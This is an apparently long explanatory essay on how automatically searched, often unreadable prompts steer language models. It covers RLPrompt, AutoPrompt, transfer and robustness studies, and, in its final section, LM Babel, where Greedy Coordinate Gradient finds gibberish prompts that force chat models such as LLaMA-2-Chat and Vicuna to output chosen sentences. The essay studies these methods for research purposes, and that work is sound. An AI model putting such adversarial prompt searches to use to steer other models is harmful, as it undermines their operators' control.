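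1. The writer starts from the word "classification" and produces 16 prompts, one token at a time, choosing each token at random from the 256 it currently rates highest.
2. The program combines each prompt with the labelled examples. With film reviews, it puts the prompt between the review and a blank.
3. The task model fills the blank, and the program computes a reward from the probabilities of the label words, such as "great" and "terrible".
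4. The program adjusts the small layer so that the writer becomes more likely to produce prompts with high rewards.

The search runs for 12,000 rounds to find a five-token prompt, after which the small layer is no longer needed and only the prompt is kept. The search doesn't need the task model's gradients, so it could also work on a model that outsiders can reach only by sending it text.

For classification, the reward depends on a gap:

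gap = P(right label) − P(most likely wrong label)

The gap is positive when the model answers correctly and negative when it doesn't. The program multiplies a positive gap by 200 and a negative one by 180, then averages over the examples. This makes it hard for a prompt to score well by pushing the model toward the same answer every time. Suppose a prompt makes the model give "great" a probability of 0.9 and "terrible" 0.1 for every review. It scores 160 on each positive review and −144 on each negative one, which averages to 8 if there are equal numbers of each. A prompt that makes the model give the right label a probability of 0.6 every time has a gap of 0.2 and scores 40.

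Rewards also need adjusting because some inputs are easier than others. In Deng and colleagues' second task, rewriting negative reviews as positive ones or the reverse, some sentences need only a new word or two, so almost any prompt gets a high reward on them. The program therefore takes each prompt's reward on a sentence, subtracts the average reward of all the prompts tried on that sentence, and divides by their standard deviation. If two prompts earn 90 and 70 on an easy sentence, and 30 and 10 on a hard one, the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1 in both cases, so a mediocre prompt no longer looks good because it was tried on an easy sentence. Without this step, training easily collapsed until the team retuned the reward scale.

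### Results with 16 examples per class

The main test used RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, on seven datasets: six of reviews to sort by sentiment and one of news articles to sort by topic. Each method could use 16 labelled examples per class for training and another 16 for choosing between results. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 75.8 |
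| A mixture of real tokens and 50 learned vectors | 74.7 |
| RLPrompt, two tokens | 74.4 |
| One worked example per class in the prompt | 72.2 |
| Retraining all of the model's parameters | 69.5 |
| Soft prompt | 69.2 |
| Short handwritten prompt | 68.6 |
| Written instructions | 66.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 56.7 |

(For written instructions, the paper prints an average of 58.5, but the seven scores in that row average 66.7.)

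RLPrompt did beat the handwritten prompts, but the comparison favoured it. It could try up to 192,000 five-token prompts against labelled examples, while each dataset had only one short handwritten prompt, which nobody had tuned on those examples. The prompt for reviews was "It was", followed by the blank. The written instructions described the task and its labels in full, yet they did slightly worse on average than the short handwritten prompts. RoBERTa was trained to fill in blanks, not to follow instructions, so describing the task was not an obvious way to get its best performance.

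AutoPrompt's triggers had reached 91.4% on film reviews in 2020, but with far more labelled data. With 16 examples per class, AutoPrompt reached only 75.0% on the same kind of review, compared with 92.5% for RLPrompt.

RLPrompt did less well when there were many classes. On four more datasets with up to 14 classes, retraining the whole model scored an average of 84.1%, compared with 68.0% for RLPrompt's five-token prompts and 40.2% for handwritten prompts.

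### Some of the nonsense is emphatic English

Deng and colleagues found that certain words kept coming up in their prompts, including "Absolutely", "Totally", "downright" and "VERY" for sentiment and "Reports", "Staff", "Stories" and "Information" for news. These words make more sense once we remember where the prompt goes. A film review followed by "Absolutely" and a blank is ordinary English, and a word like "great" or "terrible" would fit naturally in the blank.

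With the one-word prompt "Absolutely", RoBERTa-large reached 91.7% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 92.5% for learned five-token prompts and 82.8% for "It was". So a single English word in its normal sense gives most of the improvement on this dataset, and the longer, stranger learned prompts add little.

The team then built prompts from these words by hand to see whether they combine in a regular way:

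| Prompt after the review | RoBERTa-large (%) | GPT-2-large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| downright | 80.6 | 86.7 |
| Really downright | 90.4 | 89.1 |
| Absolutely | 91.7 | 87.8 |
| Absolutely Absolutely | 89.2 | 72.3 |
| Absolutely VERY absolute VERY absolute | 92.7 | 73.8 |

Adding "Really" to "downright" helped both models. Repeating "Absolutely" lowered RoBERTa-large's score by 2.5 points and GPT-2-large's by 15.5. The combinations' scores could not have been predicted from the scores of the individual words, so these results offer little support for the idea that the prompts follow a grammar.

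Emphatic English doesn't explain why the string "imentariesariesaryary" reached 80% on news articles with RoBERTa-large, compared with 76.9% for the handwritten prompt "News:". Its pieces occur at the ends of many English words, but none has an obvious connection with news. The string is a much better candidate for a secret expression than "Absolutely", although one such string doesn't show that its pieces mean anything elsewhere.

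### Rewriting reviews, and the price of fluency

For the rewriting task, the program gave versions of GPT-2 a five-token prompt, then the original sentence in quotation marks, then an opening quotation mark for the model to continue. One learned prompt for making a sentence positive was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Each output received scores for keeping the content, having the right sentiment and being fluent. The main measure multiplies the three scores for each sentence and averages the results.

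On GPT-2-xl, the largest version, the learned prompts averaged 61.4 on this measure and three handwritten ones averaged 53.4. But the handwritten prompts varied widely, and the best of them scored 62.3, about the same as the best learned prompt, at 62.8. That handwritten prompt introduced the sentence with "Here is some text" and asked for a rewrite that was "more positive" or "more negative". On this task, RLPrompt's nonsense prompts did better on average because the other handwritten prompts were weaker, not because they outperformed a good English instruction by much.

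Learned prompts such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" seem to work mainly by making GPT-2 write a second sentence about the same thing as the first. For every method, the program generated 32 outputs for each sentence and kept the one with the highest reward. With no prompt at all, this selection already gave a sentiment score of 94.8, compared with 94.2 for the learned prompts, so the prompts are probably not a coded way of saying "make this positive". They did raise the content score, from 37.4 to 72.1. Words such as "Comparison", "contrasts" and "Difference", which appear in several of the prompts, could plausibly keep GPT-2 on the same subject through their ordinary English meanings.

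Wang and colleagues later ran RLPrompt on GPT-2. It scored 51.0 when they chose the best of 32 outputs, but only 10.4 when the model produced a single output by always taking the most likely token.

Deng and colleagues also tried to get readable prompts from the same search. At each position, they allowed only the 20 tokens with the highest probability under GPT-2, given the preceding prompt tokens. Average perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82, and one of the new prompts was "I love my life (". The content score fell from 72.1 to 52.4, and the main measure from 61.4 to about 46.7.

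The score dropped when prompts were limited to five very predictable tokens, but a longer readable prompt would not necessarily score lower. The team took the drop as a sign that models use prompts differently from people. But the restriction removed far more than nonsense. It allowed only twenty choices at each of the five positions, which cut the number of possible prompts from about 3 × 10²³ to 3.2 million. The best handwritten prompt was readable and scored 62.3, but the restricted search could not have found it because it was much longer than five tokens.

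### Trying the prompts on other models

To test transfer, Deng and colleagues learned two-token prompts for film reviews on each of seven models and tried them on all seven. These accuracies are for the smallest and largest model of each family:

| Model used in the search | On distilRoBERTa | On RoBERTa-large | On distilGPT-2 | On GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distilRoBERTa | 78.5 | 77.2 | 65.5 | 59.8 |
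| RoBERTa-large | 76.8 | 90.7 | 68.8 | 78.8 |
| distilGPT-2 | 73.1 | 82.5 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2-large | 69.0 | 87.8 | 65.5 | 88.1 |

(The caption of the original heatmap and its axis labels disagree about which axis shows the model used in the search. The table follows the labels, which fit the paper's text.)

Some prompts transferred almost perfectly. Those learned on GPT-2-medium gave RoBERTa-large 90.5%, against 90.7% for its own prompts. This is striking because RoBERTa fills in blanks using the text on both sides, while GPT-2 only continues a text from left to right. Other transfers were poor, such as the 59.8% when prompts from distilRoBERTa went to GPT-2-large, where guessing would give about 50%. Prompts from large models generally lost accuracy on small ones, while those from small models often held up on large ones. (Melamed and colleagues later found the opposite pattern with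 their own prompts.)

Deng and colleagues concluded that different models share much of the structure that these prompts activate. That may well be true, but the structure all seven models share includes English. "Absolutely" works on both RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-large because both learned how people use the word. The transfer tests covered only film reviews and sentence rewriting, so they don't show whether "imentariesariesaryary", which is harder to explain, works on any other model.

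The rewriting test gave a further hint that plain English matters more as models grow. The handwritten prompts did worse than every set of learned prompts on the two smallest versions of GPT-2, but on the two largest they generally did better than learned prompts from other versions.

### How many strings are readable?

A search like this is likely to find nonsense however language models work internally, because only a tiny share of the roughly 3 × 10²³ five-token strings can be readable. Even if a readable string could have any of 1,000 tokens at each position, which is a generous assumption, only 10¹⁵ strings would be readable, or about one in 300 million. If readable and unreadable strings were equally likely to work, about 300 million unreadable prompts would work for every readable one.

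Readable strings are surely more likely to work, but they would need to be 300 million times more likely to make up even half of the successes. Even if only one unreadable string in a trillion worked, about 300 billion of them would work in total. A search that scores prompts only by reward doesn't penalize them for being unreadable.

A string that ends in "Absolutely" can be unreadable without using any unknown vocabulary. About 6 × 10¹⁸ five-token strings end in that word, and hardly any of them are readable. If the other four tokens don't hurt performance, or happen to help a little, the search may keep one of these strings. The prompt then looks baffling, although most of its effect comes from one familiar word.

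The size of the search space therefore explains why learned prompts are usually unreadable, but not why any given nonsense string works, which depends on how the model processes it. It is also an incomplete account of RLPrompt, which tries far too few strings to sample the space evenly and instead follows a search path with its own biases.

*Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2024) traced one of these biases to the small trainable layer. To choose the next token, the writer estimates the eventual reward of each of about 50,000 tokens. It computes all these estimates from a vector of only 768 numbers, so it cannot set them independently. Training mostly corrects the estimates for tokens that the writer already chooses often. Estimates for unlikely tokens can remain far too high. The search then wastes effort on these tokens, so some of the prompts' strangeness comes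 from RLPrompt's own estimation errors.

To fix this, they considered only the 10,000 tokens that a language model found most likely at each position, and gave most of the low-scoring ones among these a probability of exactly zero. Average accuracy on seven datasets rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.8%. One prompt for film reviews was "This language delivery feels consistently", which leads naturally into the blank, and one for news was "news Ed Sherman Staff Interview". These are still odd, as expected when 10,000 tokens allow 10²⁰ five-token strings. But discarding the least likely 80% of the vocabulary did not lower average accuracy, so RLPrompt's success did not come from the rarest tokens.

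Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, put the argument about the search space in mathematical form. Suppose we want a question that makes a model give a particular answer. An ordinary search minimises only the first of these two terms:

−log P(answer | question) − log P(question)

The second term is large for questions to which the model assigns low probability. Leaving it out means treating every string as equally plausible before the search begins, and most strings are gibberish. By Bayes' rule, searching with the sum of the two terms is equivalent to looking for the most probable question given the answer.

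They tested this on 371 questions with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. Using only the first term, Greedy Coordinate Gradient found gibberish strings that made the model more confident in the answer than the real question did. When the search started from random tokens, adding the second term still produced gibberish, such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" for a question about Roger Federer.

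A different procedure worked much better. It started from a question written by a model trained to write questions from answers, then repeatedly proposed small edits and accepted or rejected them at random, with odds that favoured a low combined value of the two terms. For Federer, it ended on "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". The model's confidence in the answers was slightly lower than with the real questions. So the missing term explains much of the gibberish, but a search can also produce gibberish because it starts there and cannot reach readable text.

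### Readable prompts that work just as well

If gibberish prompts were especially effective, readable prompts of the same length should do clearly worse. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) searched for readable prompts for GPT-2-large. Their search moves the prompt's vectors in the direction that lowers the loss, adds random noise that shrinks over time, and then replaces each vector with the nearest real token's vector. The loss includes a small penalty for improbable prompts.

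With no learned prompt, the model classified 66.5% of film reviews correctly. A gibberish prompt beginning "Compl disgusting", with a perplexity of over a million, raised this to 87.6%. The prompt *Kubrick, "The Shining*, with a perplexity of 13, reached 87.5%. On product reviews, "scathing." scored 83.1% and the gibberish prompt scored 82.2%.

These are selected examples, and most of the prompts the search found were much less readable. The penalty, which mildly favors likely text, reduced the typical perplexity of ten-token prompts for film reviews from about 940,000 to 19,000, which is still very high. It also raised average accuracy from 87.6% to 88.9% on film reviews and from 75.3% to 86.4% on product reviews.

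That may not hold for every search. *ADAPT* (2026) reports tests that used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to look for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. The search succeeded less when the fluency penalty was higher. A strong penalty can rule out good strings along with bad ones, as it seems to have done in RLPrompt.

"Kubrick" and "The Shining" are familiar words, but they aren't an instruction to sort reviews. Shi and colleagues found no prompt that stated its task, so they looked for other reasons the prompts worked. One was topic, since the best prompts, together with GPT-3's continuations of them, contained many more words from the relevant subject than random sentences did.

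The other reason was that some prompts reduced the model's bias toward particular labels. A language model may give one label word a higher probability than another before it is given any evidence, because that word is more common. To measure this bias, the researchers gave the model a neutral sentence such as "This is a movie review" and checked how evenly it divided its probability between the labels. Prompts that produced a more even split tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.61 for film reviews, 0.75 for product reviews and 0.43 for news. A word like "disappointing" may help by offsetting a model's bias toward "positive".

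They then searched for prompts without labelled examples, rewarding only balanced answers and a good fit with the subject. These prompts reached 88.2% on film reviews, about the same as those learned from labelled data. Much of a learned prompt's benefit on this task can therefore come from correcting a bias and indicating the subject, neither of which requires an instruction in English or any other language.

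This could also explain why RLPrompt is less sensitive to the choice of labels. When Deng and colleagues replaced the labels "terrible" and "great" with "negative" and "positive", the handwritten prompt's score fell from 82.8% to 76.8%, while newly learned prompts stayed at about 92%. Unlike a fixed phrase, a new search can correct for whatever bias the new labels bring.

### Models trained to follow instructions

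Shi and colleagues suggested that they found no instructions because GPT-2-large had not been trained to follow them. The same limit applies to RLPrompt's original results. Deng and colleagues tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, none as large as GPT-3, and left the "secret language" to future work.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues, one of whom was a joint first author of RLPrompt, ran the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model trained to follow instructions. Its prompts averaged 67.5% over six classification datasets, slightly less than the 69.6% for one worked example per class. Readable instructions from an automatic optimiser, combined with such examples, averaged 75.8%. The gap between RLPrompt and the worked examples was largest on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where they scored 42.4% and 61.9%. When the model had to rewrite reviews with a single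 output per sentence, RLPrompt scored 4.1 and two worked examples scored 54.4.

RLPrompt still won on some tasks, such as questions about everyday physical common sense, where its prompts scored 85.9%, compared with 75.4% for worked examples. The best classification results in the comparison came from worked examples from which a search had deleted many of the tokens, leaving text that looks like gibberish. Accuracy averaged 77.5% when the search started from one example per class and 81.3% when it started from four. Unreadable prompts can therefore still beat readable ones on a newer model, but the most successful ones here were made by deleting tokens from ordinary English.

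## AutoPrompt's prompts after shuffling, deletion and a change of model

Some, but not all, of RLPrompt's prompts kept working on other models. In 2023, two teams ran more thorough tests on prompts from AutoPrompt, the gradient-guided token search that Shin and colleagues published in 2020. One team edited the prompts and the other changed the model. To interpret their results, we need to know what the prompts were doing, which is less obvious than AutoPrompt's scores suggest.

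### What AutoPrompt achieved

AutoPrompt helped BERT even more than RoBERTa on film reviews. BERT classified 63.2% of the reviews correctly with a handwritten prompt ("this movie was", followed by a blank) and 82.3% with a learned one.

The second task was inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AutoPrompt put a blank and a few learned tokens between the two sentences. In one example, the tokens "concretepathic workplace" stood between "Two dogs are wrestling and hugging" and "There is no dog wrestling and hugging". Filling the blank with a word like "nobody" or "nor" counted as answering that the sentences contradict each other. RoBERTa scored 69.3% on the SICK-E dataset, balanced so that guessing would score 33.3%. Shin and colleagues gave no score for a handwritten prompt on this task.

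The third task was recalling facts, using a collection called LAMA. Each fact has a subject (Dante), a relation (place of birth) and an answer (Florence), and the model has to fill in the answer. AutoPrompt learned one prompt for each of 41 relations. BERT's first choice was correct for 43.3% of the facts, compared with 31.1% for handwritten prompts. The results varied greatly between relations, as these examples for BERT show:

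| Relation | Handwritten prompt | Correct (%) | Learned prompt, placed between subject and blank | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | The native language of (subject) is (blank) | 74.5 | PA communerug speaks proper | 84.9 |
| Musical genre | (subject) plays (blank) music | 0.7 | freaking genre orchestra fiction acid | 60.0 |
| Position in a team | (subject) plays in (blank) position | 0.5 | played colors skier ↔ defensive | 41.7 |
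| Capital | (subject) is the capital of (blank) | 81.1 | boasts native territory traditionally called | 63.3 |

The learned prompts gained most where the handwritten prompt was vague. For example, "Plays in (blank) position" doesn't mention sport, while the learned prompt's "skier" and "defensive" at least suggest it. The handwritten prompt did better where a short English phrase expressed the relation exactly, as with capitals.

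### Asking for a fact or supplying the answer

The score for team positions is much simpler to explain, because the prompt "played colors skier ↔ defensive" makes BERT answer "midfielder" whoever the player is. Of the 952 facts about positions, 397 have that answer. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that with the learned prompt BERT got all 397 right and none of the other 555. So the prompt isn't a secret way of asking what position someone plays.

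Five other learned prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time: "jazz" for genre, "politician" for occupation, "IBM" for employer, "piano" for instrument and "bishop" for position held. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by banning prompts from containing proper nouns or any token that was an answer in the training data. But the prompt for occupation was "supporters studied politicians musician turned", and the ban apparently didn't cover the plural "politicians".

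The search could learn these answers because it used up to 1,000 training facts for each relation. Researchers had assumed that keeping these facts out of the test would prevent this, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help anyone work out where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues checked this by trying to predict the test facts without a language model. A program that always gave the most common training answer for the relation got 17.3% right. One that also used the words in the subject's name got 24.6%. It had learned that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe.

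Zhong and colleagues then ran two control experiments to see whether prompts can exploit such patterns. In the first, they replaced BERT's parameters with random numbers. The resulting network contained no factual knowledge, so any correct answers had to come from what the prompt had picked up from the training facts. Soft prompts still got about 20% right, mostly by producing the common answers. AutoPrompt got 0%, which the researchers attributed to its search being harder.

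The second control replaced only the vectors for BERT's tokens and kept the rest of the trained network. With the prompts AutoPrompt found, this model got 57.5% of the continents and 30.3% of the team positions right, in both cases only by giving the most common answer. A hard prompt can therefore convey an answer learned from the training facts, although AutoPrompt seems to need a partly trained network to find such a prompt.

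Zhong and colleagues also divided the test facts into easy and hard. A fact was easy if the program that looked at names could predict it, or if BERT could after they randomised either all of the model's parameters or just its token vectors and retrained it on the training facts. On the easy facts, AutoPrompt raised BERT's accuracy from 41.5% with handwritten prompts to 68.2%. On the hard facts, accuracy rose only from 24.3% to 26.7%. Much of AutoPrompt's advantage therefore came from facts that were predictable from the training data.

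Some learned prompts may have done more than supply an answer, since they also helped with hard facts. For the relation between a place and its country, accuracy on hard facts rose from 29.2% to 47.6%, so that prompt probably conveyed something about the relation. BERT may well have known many of the easy facts, and the split cannot show how it got a particular one right.

Readable prompts can also favour a common answer. With the prompt "has the position of", BERT answered "bishop" for 9.5% of people. Adding "a" at the end raised this to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people were bishops. Shi and colleagues' prompts for film reviews seemed to work partly by reducing a model's bias toward one label, whereas many of AutoPrompt's fact prompts seem to add a bias that happens to improve test scores.

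### Editing the prompt

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) tested AutoPrompt on natural language inference with RoBERTa-large. They used CommitmentBank (CB), which consists of short texts, and MNLI, a much larger collection of sentence pairs. For each dataset, they drew four random samples of 200 training pairs and learned a ten-token prompt from each. The best CB prompt, "diagnoses undert fueling Hist setups prev bound advertisers paper records", reached 75.0% accuracy, and the worst reached 57.1%.

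For comparison, they used a handwritten template with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". But they also retrained all of the model's parameters on the same 200 pairs for use with this template, whereas AutoPrompt left the model unchanged. The average accuracies were:

| Test | Learned prompt, CB (%) | Learned prompt, MNLI (%) | Handwritten template and retrained model, CB (%) | Handwritten template and retrained model, MNLI (%) |
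|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 68.3 | 37.7 | 95.1 | 65.5 |
| All prompt tokens shuffled | 54.2 | 34.3 | 92.7 | 59.3 |
| One token deleted (range over positions) | 59.4–65.6 | 36.6–37.9 | 93.3–96.0 | 55.4–65.4 |
| First 7 of 10 learned tokens, or all 3 handwritten ones, deleted | 57.6 | 36.0 | 94.6 | 52.6 |
| Prompt or model trained on the other dataset | 42.9 | 36.1 | 43.8 | 43.4 |

Ishibashi and colleagues concluded that learned prompts depend much more on token order than handwritten ones do. Their comparison cannot support this, because the handwritten prompt consists only of a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma, placed around the two sentences and the blank. Shuffling three punctuation marks reveals very little about how shuffling affects an ordinary instruction. The marks also mattered little on CB, where the retrained model still scored 94.6% after all three were deleted.

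On CB, shuffling the learned prompts lowered their accuracy by 14 points, and for all four prompts, accuracy fell further when the shuffle changed the order more. Their performance therefore depends on the order of their tokens as well as the tokens themselves. The evidence is thin because CB's test set has only 56 pairs, so 14 points is about eight pairs. On MNLI, the learned prompts started at 37.7%, barely better than guessing between three labels, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

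Deleting tokens lowered the prompts' accuracy gradually, but they did not fail completely. Removing a single token lowered accuracy on CB by 3 to 9 points, depending on the token's position. Accuracy was 51.3% after deleting the last seven tokens and 57.6% after deleting the first seven. The paper also gives averages for deletions at random positions, but its figure for one random deletion on CB, 56.7%, is lower than the figure for any single position, so the results by position are safer to use. Ishibashi and colleagues call the prompts highly sensitive to deletion in their abstract and relatively robust to it in their conclusion.

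In another test, the prompt stayed the same and two annotators rewrote the second sentence in 100 sentence pairs, once to keep the correct label and once to reverse it. For example, one first sentence mentions the Withers' eldest boy. The original second sentence, "The Wither's only had daughters", contradicts it, as does the rewrite "The Wither's did not have sons". The other rewrite, "The Wither's had a boy", follows from it.

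| Second sentence | Learned prompt, CB (%) | Learned prompt, MNLI (%) | Handwritten template and retrained model, CB (%) | Handwritten template and retrained model, MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.5 | 40.5 | 95.5 | 71.0 |
| Rewritten, same label | 55.5 | 43.2 | 93.0 | 66.7 |
| Rewritten, label reversed | 42.3 | 39.4 | 41.8 | 61.2 |

Ishibashi and colleagues call AutoPrompt the more robust method because its accuracy fell less, but its accuracy also started lower. After the labels were reversed, both methods scored about 42% on CB, and the retrained model was still 22 points ahead of AutoPrompt on MNLI. The retrained model's sharp drop on CB looks like the obstinacy that Chen and colleagues described, in which a model keeps its answer after the meaning has changed.

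The learned prompts also worked poorly on another dataset for the same task. On CB, prompts learned from MNLI scored 42.9%, while prompts learned from CB scored 68.3%. A prompt that meant "does this follow?" should work on both. However, the MNLI prompts didn't work well on MNLI either, and the retrained models' scores fell even more when they switched datasets. Both methods seem to have captured a good deal about the particular dataset, which fits what Zhong and colleagues found with facts.

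### Moving the prompt to another model

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues learned five-token prompts for LAMA's 41 relations on 15 models and tested each model's prompts on the others. The models came from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, BART and T5 families and had 60 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of facts recalled correctly. The last column is for prompts from a search that used two models.

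| Model tested | Handwritten prompts | Its own learned prompts | BERT-base's prompts | Prompts from BERT-base and T5-large together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 41.1 |
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 49.5 | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 38.6 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 7.2 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2-large | 15.5 | 12.9 | 18.0 | 22.3 |
| BART-large | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.7 | 33.7 |
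| T5-large | 28.2 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 44.5 |
| Average of all 15 models | 22.0 | 32.6 | 26.9 | 29.5 |

Prompts usually worked best on the model that produced them. GPT-2-large was an exception. It did better with BERT-base's prompts than with its own, evidently because AutoPrompt had searched badly on it. Prompts lost little accuracy when moved between two sizes of BERT, and more when moved to a different type of model. Prompts from larger models tended to lose more accuracy on other models (a correlation of 0.6), which Rakotonirina and colleagues could not explain.

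Even so, BERT-base's prompts beat the handwritten ones on average, so they were not tied entirely to one set of weights. Soft prompts, by comparison, hardly transferred. With vectors learned on BERT-base, that model recalled 48.3% of the facts, while RoBERTa-base recalled 2.3% and GPT-2 0.01%.

Zhong and colleagues' objection applies to these averages too. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 26.9% on this test, the same as the average for BERT-base's prompts. That baseline has an unfair advantage because it takes the common answers from the test itself, and the matching scores don't prove that the transferred prompts worked this way. But a prompt that makes several models answer "jazz" would count as a successful transfer even if it didn't work as a question about genre in any of them.

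To make prompts transfer better to other models, Rakotonirina and colleagues used BERT-base's gradients to propose replacement tokens and T5-large to test the candidates and pick the best. On the 13 models not used in the search, the resulting prompts had an average accuracy of 27.4%, compared with 24.7% for prompts from BERT-base alone. On BERT-base itself, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 41.1%.

Using two models does not guarantee a prompt that works on a third, and the results depended heavily on which models were used. Pairing BERT-base with GPT-2-medium raised the average over all 15 models by only 0.1 points. With T5-large proposing tokens and GPT-2-medium choosing, the average was 16.0%, worse than the 18.9% for T5-large alone.

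### English words and token order

Rakotonirina and colleagues then looked for what distinguished the prompts that transferred best. They counted how many of the words in each set of prompts were real English words, and measured how much of the original accuracy was left after shuffling:

| Models used in the search | Average accuracy on 15 models (%) | Real English words (%) | Share of accuracy left after shuffling (%) |
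|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and T5-large | 29.5 | 86.0 | 27.9 |
| BERT-base and GPT-2-medium | 27.0 | 88.6 | 24.5 |
| BERT-base | 26.9 | 81.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-2-medium | 18.9 | 68.8 | 32.4 |
| T5-large | 18.9 | 71.9 | 36.0 |
| T5-large and GPT-2-medium | 16.0 | 73.3 | 35.8 |

The finding about English words is fairly well supported. The three sets with the most real words also transferred best, though all three used BERT-base to propose the tokens, so BERT-base may be the cause. A plausible explanation for the finding is that AutoPrompt can join fragments into strings like "slalomgraphers", which another model's tokenizer may split differently, whereas common English words appear often in most models' training data.

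The finding about order is weaker. The best set depended slightly less on order than BERT-base's own prompts, but the three sets that kept the most accuracy after shuffling transferred worst. Rakotonirina and colleagues say they have not shown that either property causes better transfer. The firmer result is that every set lost most of its accuracy after shuffling. This agrees with the result on CB and comes from a far larger test of over 25,000 facts.

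The prompts suggest why order matters. BERT-base's prompt for a company's location was "contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in", and its prompt for a product's manufacturer was "isn altitudes binary marketed by". Both end in an ordinary English phrase that leads into the blank, and shuffling breaks that phrase up. Deleting the last token of BERT-base's prompts, which would reduce "marketed by" to "marketed", also caused a huge drop in accuracy.

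The prompts that worked best on their own model were also closest in meaning to the handwritten ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues used a separate program to turn both kinds of prompt into vectors, then measured how much closer each learned prompt was to the handwritten prompt for its own relation than to those for other relations. Across the six sets, this difference had a correlation of more than 0.9 with accuracy on the source model. We would have no reason to expect this if the prompts used a private vocabulary. But the prompts that transferred best were less similar to the handwritten ones than BERT-base's own prompts were, so this similarity does not explain transfer.

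### Tests on newer models

Researchers have since repeated the editing tests on newer models, this time with ordinary prompts for comparison, and found that both unreadable and ordinary prompts are brittle. In their later study of evil twins, Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling ruined both learned and natural prompts on models with up to 12 billion parameters. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) deleted tokens one at a time on 17 open models and found that a single token usually accounted for most of a prompt's effect, whichever kind of prompt it was.

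There is less new evidence about moving AutoPrompt-style nonsense between models. Interest in using it to extract facts faded once models could follow plain instructions, and recent transfer tests mostly use optimised prompts that people can read. Their results are mixed:

- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 as well, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3. A few did worse than the prompt the search had started from.
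- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving optimised instructions between models lowered accuracy on an inference dataset by 1.4 points on average.
- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt optimised for one model improved another model's puzzle accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16.

Readable prompts can also be brittle to a change of model, so a prompt's failure to transfer is not evidence that it was written in one model's private language.

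The closest recent equivalent to AutoPrompt's nonsense is fluent English prompts that have nothing to do with the task. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a model write such prompts, rejected any that contained words related to the task, and kept revising the ones that scored best. On Qwen3.5-27B, the prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for prompts from an optimiser that could describe the task. On a version with 0.8 billion parameters, they scored slightly lower than a standard request to reason step by step.

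Batorski and colleagues concluded from their transfer tests that these effects depend on the combination of model, benchmark and prompt. Yet on Qwen3.5-27B, one irrelevant prompt shared by all seven benchmarks averaged 73.3%, as good as using a separate prompt for each. The prompts were therefore very unlikely to be coded descriptions of the individual tasks, at least on that model.

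## LM Babel: nonsense that makes a model write a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for gibberish prompts that would make chat models write a chosen sentence word for word, such as "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." They called these prompts LM Babel and asked whether models understand a language of their own. An unreadable prompt can raise a model's accuracy just by correcting a bias or making a common answer more likely, but that explanation is much less plausible when the output is a whole sentence.

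### The search and its success rates

They used chat models from 2023: LLaMA-2-Chat, from Meta, and Vicuna, which other researchers made by training LLaMA models further on conversations that users had shared. Each came in two sizes, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). Three of their target sets came from ordinary text: the first sentences of 200 Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines, and the first sentences of 200 business emails.

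For each target sentence, Greedy Coordinate Gradient started with a prompt of 20 exclamation marks and searched for changes that would make the model more likely to reply with that sentence. It tested 256 candidate swaps in each of 1,000 rounds, or about 256,000 prompts per target, which took roughly half an hour of graphics-card time.

The model then replied to the finished prompt, always choosing its most likely next token. A prompt succeeded if the reply contained the target exactly, even if the model went on to write more.

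| Model | Wikipedia (%) | News headlines (%) | Emails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 | 40 | 35 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71 | 44 | 35 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40 | 29 | 20 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30 | 13 | 13 |

When given strings of random tokens, by contrast, the models typically replied that the question made no sense. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna was easier to steer because its training for helpfulness made it more likely to respond to strange inputs.

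The search succeeded much more often with short targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20% of the time on Vicuna-7B and less than 10% on LLaMA2-7B. Some decline is inevitable, because an exact match requires every token to be right. If each token had an independent 95% chance of being right, a 10-token target would match exactly 60% of the time and a 25-token target only 28%. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on LLaMA2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

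### Likely text is easier to produce than random text

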